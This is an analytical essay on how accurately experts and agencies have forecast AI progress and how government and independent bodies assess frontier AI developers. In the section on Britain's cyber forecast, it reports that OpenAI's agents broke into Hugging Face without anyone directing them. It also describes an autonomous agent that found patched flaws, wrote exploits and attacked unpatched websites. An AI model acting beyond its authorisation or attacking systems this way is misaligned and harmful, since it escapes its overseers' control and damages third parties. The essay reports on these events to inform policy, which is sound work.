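OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

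The four outcomes are weak grounds for officials to listen to AI specialists and ignore generalists. They all followed from language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were equally accurate. Both groups also expected carbon capture and cheap green hydrogen to arrive sooner than they did, so the participants weren't simply slow to believe in new technology.

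Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither changed the other's views much. An agency that hopes to settle a dispute about AI by having optimists and pessimists debate it should probably expect the same.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

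Forecasters had improved by 2025, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts from a survey with that year's results. The median forecasts were basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and fairly close on two tests of software repair and computer use. But the median forecast for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had relied on how hard the puzzles seemed instead of extrapolating the trend.

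One analyst's later forecasts show how uneven the errors can be. In mid-January 2026, the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year, which she revisited in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had expected the best model's time horizon to reach 24 hours by December. By early March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative to her. She had also predicted that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer she decided that this prediction had also failed, but then found the evidence more ambiguous than she had assumed.

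Her forecast for Epoch AI's capabilities index looks much better. She expected 169 by December, up from 154, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. A surprise on one benchmark moves the index only a little. The time-horizon forecast may never be scored properly, because METR can't reliably measure time horizons as long as 24 hours.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts. Most of its questions concern 2027, 2030 or later, so it has little track record yet. The early signs resemble those from 2022. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and we can't tell from an early miss on a benchmark how far to move that date.

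*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated how fast some measures would improve. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, but the best models had reached about 75 percent by August. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

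Progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace is a fairly mild error. The scenario has AI systems outperforming the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028. (This assumes a constant pace, whereas the scenario relies on AI speeding up its own development.) The group graded its own work, and a stricter judge might have scored the qualitative predictions lower. But the group published an unflattering figure when it could have said that the scenario was only a story.

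Executives have made larger errors in predicting progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI might be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, in May 2026, Anthropic's own figure was just over 80 percent, and Anthropic presumably uses its models more than most companies do. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Both men were raising money from investors around the time they made these forecasts, so an assessor should not treat their errors as evidence about forecasters in general.

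### Britain's forecast on automated attacks

In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The report makes dated judgements using the official British probability scale, which should make them easy to score. It says that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

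On that scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent. At the midpoint of 30 percent, the NCSC's forecast scores 0.09 if the event did not happen and 0.49 if it did.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether people were also involved, so the Swiss cases don't establish that agents attacked on their own.

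The third is the most relevant. On November 16 Google published the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a system its researchers named exploit_agent. They found it on a server its operators had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, identifies the flaw the patch fixed, writes an attack on it and launches the attack against sites that have not yet updated. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites.

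Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes this as an attack that Google's analysts believe AI ran from end to end. Google's statement, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), is narrower and covers only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". A full intrusion usually also involves exploring the victim's network and removing data. The server held scripts for some of those steps, but the quoted statement doesn't establish that the agents ran them unattended.

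Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. That means between February and May 2027. The tools Google has seen so far mostly exploit simple flaws and leave obvious traces.

So the result depends on what the NCSC meant:

| Possible meaning | Deciding event | Position in December 2026 | Score at 30% |
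|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds an AI system that can do it | The best American models completed UK AISI's 32-step attack alone | Happened | 0.49 |
| AI agents do it to a real company, even unintentionally | The Hugging Face break-in | Happened | 0.49 |
| Hostile hackers do it with simple methods | exploit_agent | Happened, if Google is right that no person took part | 0.49 |
| Hostile hackers do it with advanced methods by the end of 2026 | No public case | Not known to have happened | 0.09 if none emerges |
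| Hostile hackers do it with advanced methods by the end of 2027 | Google expects one by May | Open | None yet |

The NCSC's glossary defines "vulnerability" and "frontier AI" but not "advanced". The phrase "to 2027" is also ambiguous, because it could include that year or stop at its start. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* paraphrased it as "before 2027". If Google's forecast comes true in March 2027, the NCSC will have been right under that paraphrase but wrong if its forecast covered all of 2027.

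The fourth reading seems closest to what the agency meant, since the assessment concerns hostile use of AI and the agency had a reason to include the word "advanced". On that reading, the judgement has narrowly held up. Even on the other readings, a single occurrence of an event given a 30 percent chance would not discredit the forecast. The statement that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop" has held up less well, because it gives no probability and at least one group appears to have carried out simple attacks without them.

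The NCSC's other judgements held up well, but most were safe predictions. Five of its six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", and the much riskier forecast on full automation appears only in the body of the text. One of the better tests of its forecasting was its view that AI would highly likely improve existing methods of attack and not create new ones. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that AI had not invented new ways to attack, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026). Horne was in effect assessing his own agency's forecast, but Google also found that the mechanics of intrusions had not changed.

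The agency also expected AI to help skilled attackers find zero-days, flaws that nobody has patched yet. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That fits the forecast, although the count can't show how many of the attacks involved AI.

UK AISI twice underestimated how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks within half a year, even though its government specialists had early access to the models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, which raises the expected growth in task length over a year from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The next two models it reported on exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

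The NCSC has since issued *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the agency expects that by 2028 someone will likely use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure. This is easier to score than the 2025 judgement because it specifies the type of attack and victim. Whoever scores it will still have to decide how much malware must rely on AI to count as "AI-powered", and whether "by 2028" includes 2028.

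### Did Chinese progress surprise the agencies?

In late June 2026, the week of the Five Eyes warning on AI and hacking, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had got closer to the American frontier "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". If so, an official forecast was wrong, which affects how far to trust the next estimate of their lag.

The article attributes its account of the mood behind the warning to unnamed officials. It gives no earlier estimate, and neither does the public statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which never mentions China or Japan. The statement predicts that frontier models will exceed "current industry expectations", which are not the agencies' own.

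Some of what Axios reported is easy to confirm. Chinese open models did improve that month, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and UK AISI's figures suggest that the lag in cyber skills had shortened since 2025. The evidence on Japan is much weaker. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had launched a product that switches between other companies' publicly available models, and the claim that it matched Anthropic's Mythos came from Sakana itself. The product shows how easily a customer can combine American models, but it provides very little evidence about Japan's ability to train one.

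Other officials gave shorter estimates of the lag than the tests support. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American capabilities, according to CyberScoop. He attributed this to what his committee had heard from industry leaders, who may want faster approval for their own products. CAISI's results a few weeks later implied a lag of about six months.

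It is plausible that the officials were surprised, since Senator Warner had said much the same about DeepSeek in January 2025. But officials who want companies to act quickly would probably call the progress unexpected either way, so the remark is very weak evidence of surprise. An assessor should log the claim as unscored, and can score it if an agency later releases an estimate from, say, January 2026 that put the lag at 12 months.

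### Tests, deployment and company decisions

Benchmark forecasts have been the easiest to improve. Their errors were large in 2021 and 2022, but forecasters who extrapolated the trend did reasonably well by 2025. The remaining problem is that measures can stop working, as METR's did, or their reported results can change. Epoch AI had to raise the 2025 OSWorld result in its article from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publication. Assessors should state in advance which source will settle a question and the date on which they will check it.

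Whether forecasts about deployment come true depends on customers, managers and regulators as well as on models. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years. Ten years later software reads many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose job includes more than reading scans.

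In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on about half. Economists and machine-learning researchers predicted that the tools would cut the time by nearly 40 percent, but the programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools. The tools have since improved a great deal, so the result is out of date as a measurement of AI. It is still good evidence that experts can badly misjudge how a test score will carry over into ordinary work.

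Deployment can also outpace forecasts, however. In January 2026 Cotra expected the leading developers' combined annualised revenue to reach $110 billion by December. If press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that by the end of September. Companies can evidently buy AI services much faster than they reorganise their work around them, so forecasts of revenue may need to be raised and forecasts of jobs replaced lowered.

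Company decisions are different again, because a few people can reverse them overnight. In February 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not release its o3 model separately. He changed his mind within two months, and o3 came out in April. His forecast failed even though he knew the company's plans in full and was in charge of them. Errors in such forecasts have no usual direction that an assessor could correct for, so she can only use base rates, avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, and ask what would make the managers reconsider.

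The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has one of the longer records that include such forecasts. It graded 59 of its predictions from 2018 to 2024 as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. These grades are the report's own. The predictions cover company decisions, benchmarks and markets, so the lower hit rate for 2025 can't be attributed to one kind of forecast.

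The hit rate is also less informative than it seems, because Benaich's team deliberately predicts unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If ten such events each had a 10 percent chance, one would happen on average, and two hits would be a respectable result. The team doesn't give probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can tell whether it was overconfident or knowingly chose unlikely events.

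### AI systems as forecasters

Assessors could also ask AI models for the probabilities. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that models from 2023 often did about as well as random guessing and tended to be overconfident. The newer models it tested beat the average of a human crowd on Metaculus questions but did clearly worse than expert forecasters.

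Metaculus has also run contests in which programs built on language models, called bots, answer questions about events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have read the answers during training. In the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots competed on 402 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 122 of them. Metaculus reports that the professionals beat the best bot, but the margin was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). In the next contest the organisers added questions with numerical and multiple-choice answers, as Wilson and Bash describe, and the professionals stayed ahead.

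According to the Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), bots were by then better than the general public and competitive with active forecasters, but still behind the best of them. Bots are good enough to be useful for reconsidering several hundred judgements every night, which no team of analysts could do, and flagging the few whose probabilities have moved.

There are two problems with using forecasting bots to assess AI developers. Many bots run on the same few models, so ten bots that agree may provide only one or two independent forecasts. The best models also come from the companies under assessment. A model from OpenAI might be biased about whether OpenAI would pause, even if nobody at the company intended that, because its training data and feedback came through the company. An agency can check for this bias by putting the same questions to models from several developers,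 including an open Chinese one, and checking whether each model's answers favor its own developer.

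## Who makes the assessment and what keeps it independent

Human assessors, like AI models, can favour some developers over others. Most of the bodies that assessed AI developers in 2026 needed the developers' cooperation, or worked for a government that wanted those developers to beat foreign rivals. None is publicly known to cover all four of lags, hidden systems, automated research and willingness to stop.

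| Body | What it assesses | Access to developers | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Assessment Centre (UK) | AI threats to Britain | Secret intelligence and partners' expertise | No regular public assessment so far |
| UK AISI | Capabilities and safeguards of frontier models | Voluntary, often before release | Technical reports |
| CAISI (US) | American and foreign models | Voluntary for closed models | Reports until summer 2026 |
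| NSA-led testing group (US) | Hacking skills of unreleased models | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Nothing |
| Annual Threat Assessment (US) | Foreign threats | Secret intelligence on foreign targets | One public report a year |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | AI's capabilities and risks, and the government's role | Through its member agencies and consultation | A report to the White House is due in early 2027 |
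| METR | Autonomy, automated research, misbehaviour | Voluntary, with staff inside Anthropic | Reports, with some redactions |
| Epoch AI | Trends in capability, computing power and spending | Mostly public information | Most of its data |

### Britain

MI5 launched its AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) earlier in 2026, but its director general, Ken McCallum, announced it only on October 13. The centre is part of MI5 and uses experts from UK AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). McCallum said the centre's all-source assessments, which combine secret intelligence with other evidence, would "separate the bluster from the realities", CNA reported. The centre will rank AI threats, and the government will decide how to respond (UA.News, *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*).

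Press accounts of the centre's work mention terrorism, hostile states and biological weapons, but not judging whether a company would pause or how much of its research it has automated.

MI5 already houses similar centres for terrorism and state threats. The terrorism centre, which dates from 2003, may indicate how much of the AI assessment the public will see. It sets a national threat level independently of ministers, and the government publishes the level but keeps the reports behind it secret. "Severe" means that an attack is highly likely but doesn't say by when, so outsiders can't check how accurate the judgement was.

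UK AISI publishes far more, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a senior American official, who said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic didn't share Claude Mythos 5.1 with it.

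*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The delay itself did little harm. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 10 percent in 17 days. But the interruption showed that a foreign government can cut off Britain's best source of evidence with a request.

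### The United States

CAISI published the most detailed public comparisons of Chinese and American models but then stopped, and by August members of Congress were asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will soften the findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more money and influence.

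The NSA leads a separate testing programme under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release to check for dangerous hacking skills. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the agency's deputy director wants "access to all the models" but would not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. The programme excludes open-weight models, although nobody can withdraw those after release.

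The programme may be less voluntary than it sounds. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that laboratories cooperate because resisting would leave them worse off. In the weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

The director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, also publishes an Annual Threat Assessment. The March 2025 edition judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement attaches a probability to an intention, but the intention is a state's, and an official could learn little from it about what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do after a bad test. It is also hard to score, because China could have such a strategy and fail, or overtake the United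 States without one.

Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, has led the Super Intelligence Force since October 2026. Its mandate includes assessing AI's capabilities and the risks to national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar*. The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is February 1, 2027 if the count began with Trump's announcement on October 4. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* says the White House can extend the Force's work or pass it to an agency. Unless it does, the Force will produce only one report, which would soon be out of date.

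No government is known to publish a regular judgement of what AI developers intend. The Annual Threat Assessment comes closest, but it covers only foreign states. Governments have reasons to avoid the subject, since saying publicly that a company would probably not stop development could affect its share price and end its cooperation with them. Ministers may receive such judgements in secret, but nobody outside government can check them.

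### Who pays the outside assessors

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, in which several philanthropists jointly fund a proposal.

Epoch AI's largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. His foundation has also funded much work on the dangers of AI, so a sceptic could suspect its grantees of alarmism as easily as of favouring Anthropic.

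Epoch AI has also worked for a developer. OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have bargained harder for openness. Readers of the score needed to know about the arrangement, although it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

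### Foreign and domestic targets

American intelligence agencies have much less freedom to study OpenAI than to study DeepSeek. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, counts most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons". The CIA and NSA may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about such a company's domestic activities. The government generally needs a court order to wiretap the company for intelligence purposes, and has to show probable cause that it is an agent of a foreign power, which reluctance to pause a training run would not establish.

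The agencies may use public information and whatever a company agrees to give them, so the rules allow a voluntary testing programme. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). These relationships may help, but the agencies mostly get from them what the companies are willing to share.

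The FBI can investigate spying against a developer. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reported that in October prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. If the charge is true, the device might have captured managers discussing their real plans. American intelligence agencies would value that evidence but are not allowed to plant a recorder to get it.

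British law sets different limits. MI5 works inside the country and may investigate a British company to protect national security, but it needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judge to intercept communications. MI6 and GCHQ collect intelligence on people outside Britain. The law would let them target a laboratory in San Francisco on grounds of national security, but doing so would be reckless because Britain depends on American intelligence. American agencies can't ask British ones to target the laboratory for them, because the 1981 order forbids them to request activities that it bans.

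Other bodies fill part of the gap. CAISI and UK AISI test models that companies hand over, and METR can question a company's staff if the company agrees. The Federal Trade Commission, congressional committees and state governments can demand some documents, but they have little experience of estimating what an organisation will do, and each wants the documents for its own purpose.

Relaxing the rules on spying would give analysts better evidence but weaken a protection against abuse. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that American agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. An agency that could secretly watch AI companies could also watch their critics, or pass one company's secrets to a favoured competitor. Giving a civilian regulator the power to question managers under oath would be safer. Managers could still conceal their plans, but they could be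 punished for lying.

### Assessors who need the industry

CAISI has had two roles since June 2025, when the Commerce Department told it to evaluate American and foreign models and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Officials who defend a company abroad may find it harder to publish bad news about its model. The NSA also has two roles. It checks models for danger, but the president has told the national security agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly.

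UK AISI may acquire a similar conflict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British AI-testing companies win business in a domestic market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would require a wider mandate. If the institute helped a testing company find customers and later thought the company's tests were poor, it would be in an awkward position.

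Testers who depend on AI companies for access can produce a misleading assessment even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose they examine 100 models, 40 of which have a serious fault, and they always find it. If they publish every fault, a model with a clean report has none. If they leave out half of the faults to stay on good terms with the companies, 80 models get clean reports, and 20 of those are faulty. A model with a clean report then has a 25 percent chance of being faulty, and readers can't tell from the report that anything is missing.

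One remedy is to separate the people who test models from the people who write the judgements, because an analyst who never has to ask Anthropic for a model can be blunter about the company. The United States did something similar with nuclear power in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated the industry. Britain now has a version of this separation for AI, with testers at UK AISI and analysts at AITAC.

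But the separation is incomplete, because AITAC relies on UK AISI's experts, who still need the access. Companies may also share less if they know the results go to MI5. And analysts who don't run the tests can misread the results, for instance by taking a low score as the limit of what a model can do when the testers had run out of time.

A legal right to test models would deal with the cause more directly. The European Commission has this right to check compliance with the AI Act. Britain would have to legislate, and an American company could respond by not selling its best model there. A company could give up a small market more easily than the whole EU, so Britain might do better to act with other countries.

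### Officials who simplify the findings

Analysts can do careful work and still lose control of how officials describe it. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was clear that "American AI dominates". He did not mention that the evaluation had found almost no gap between American models and DeepSeek's on general knowledge.

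Simplification did more damage in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies published a short public version of their secret estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out phrases such as "we judge", which marked conclusions as opinions, and the names of the agencies that disagreed. The conclusions therefore looked more certain to voters than to officials who read the secret version.

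In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that leaders are most likely to put pressure on intelligence agencies after publicly committing themselves to a disputed policy, because being contradicted would then embarrass them. The Trump administration has made such a commitment on AI. Clayton says that "the risk of not being first is high", Hindustan Times reported, and unnamed officials say that the Force will leave the management of AI's risks mainly to the industry. If Clayton's analysts concluded that the companies manage those risks badly, he would have to present a finding that undercuts the policy of a task force he leads.

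Analysts might hesitate because of what happened under his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard. In May 2025 she removed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates for the agencies. A few weeks earlier, the council had contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever her motive, other analysts could see that the officials responsible for an unwelcome estimate had lost their posts.

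The usual remedy is for each agency that disagrees with a judgement to record its own view beside it, which takes almost no effort. The State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme gave readers a correct alternative before the war, but it didn't change the decision to invade. Officials can also pick whichever view suits them, and a department may dissent only to protect itself from blame. Requiring each dissenter to state a probability would discourage such self-protection, because later events could prove the dissenter wrong too.

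A British inquiry under Lord Butler proposed a different remedy in 2004, after similar failures over Iraq. It said the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves Britain's main assessments, should be "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in his last post. Someone who expects no further promotion has less reason to please ministers. But the rule doesn't protect junior staff, and ministers can still choose a chairman who already agrees with them.

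### One version of the truth, or several

Constantin reported that McCallum said AITAC would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments do not offer competing views. A minister in a crisis needs one figure to act on, but how a centre arrives at that figure affects how good it is.

If several teams give probabilities for the same event, the Brier scores of the teams and of their average are related by

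(f̄ − o)² = average of (f − o)² − average of (f − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average of the teams' probabilities f, and o is again the outcome. The last term measures how much the teams disagree. Say one team puts a 30 percent chance on a company having automated most of its research, and another puts it at 70 percent. If the claim is true, the teams score 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29. Their averaged forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, which is better by 0.04. The gain is the same if the claim is false.

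A minister who uses the average will therefore do better, over many such judgements, than one who trusts a team picked at random. That benefit disappears if the teams meet first and the more junior one defers, so that both write 70 percent. AITAC could collect each partner's figure separately, before any discussion, and then report "50 percent, with our partners ranging from 30 to 70". The minister would still have one figure but also know that the experts disagree.

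Setting up a rival team goes further than asking existing partners for separate figures, and it can expose an assumption that everyone in the first team shares. But the 1976 Team B exercise showed that whoever picks the rival team's members can largely decide what it will find. AI specialists are also scarce, and many have worked for the companies or hope to. An institute with $10 million a year can't easily staff two teams. A cheaper version would have two small groups spend a week each year examining the same evidence on the one judgement that would do the most harm if it were wrong.

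### Secrecy and published scores

The White House finished its rules for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the government's judgements are any good, and the government itself may never find out if it doesn't track how often they prove right.

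De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. American export controls worked this way for decades. Officials announced the encryption key length above which a product needed a licence, but kept their assessment methods classified. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a model's measured hacking skill depends on who tests it and for how long. A developer could also keep a model just below a published threshold. Even so, a company would know roughly whether to expect a review, and officials would find it harder to treat a favoured company leniently.

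Agencies could also publish scores without publishing the forecasts. Researchers reported the accuracy of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts while the reports stayed secret. An agency can show that nobody has altered an old judgement by using a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. It runs the file through the function and publishes the string on the day it signs the judgement. If it later releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the string matches, because changing a single word would produce a different one.

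The main objection to published scores is that analysts will write easier judgements. An agency with an average Brier score of 0.20 on ten hard questions could add 30 safe ones at 0.01 each, and its average would improve to about 0.06. Readers should therefore compare agencies only on questions that both have answered, and someone outside the agency should choose some of the questions. An analyst whose promotion depends on the score may also avoid giving the unusual warnings that officials most need. That is a good reason to score teams instead of individuals, though team scores don't remove the temptation.

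### Assessments that feed a race

An assessment of a rival can change what the rival does. If two governments take turns matching what they think the other spends on AI, and each overestimates by 10 percent, spending will be 2.6 times its original level after five turns each (1.1^10), although neither government wanted to be ahead. Errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low would mostly cancel out, so a small, consistent bias does more harm than a larger random error. Agencies that fear being caught by surprise have a motive to overestimate.

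Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now speaks as a participant in the AI race. After the arrest at OpenAI, he said the case showed why winning "is a national security prerogative", as Frudd reported. But if foreign spies can get inside the leading laboratories, faster development also gives them more to steal, so the case is at least as good an argument for spending on security.

An assessor can publish the range that different tests give and say how the rival would probably respond to each policy under discussion. It would be a mistake to understate the rival's progress to calm politicians. Reporting an eight-month lead as 12 months distorts the evidence as much as reporting it as four, and the politicians will stop trusting her when the truth comes out.

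A measurement that both the United States and China trusted would help more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could act as an honest broker, because it belongs to neither country and has unusual technical skill. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something similar at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House's request to withhold models became public the same week. Beijing would have little reason to accept an evaluator that shares intelligence with Washington and can lose its access to American models when Washington asks. The institute could still publish methods that Chinese researchers can run themselves. Neither country would then have to trust Britain's results, because both could reproduce them. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is already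 free to use.
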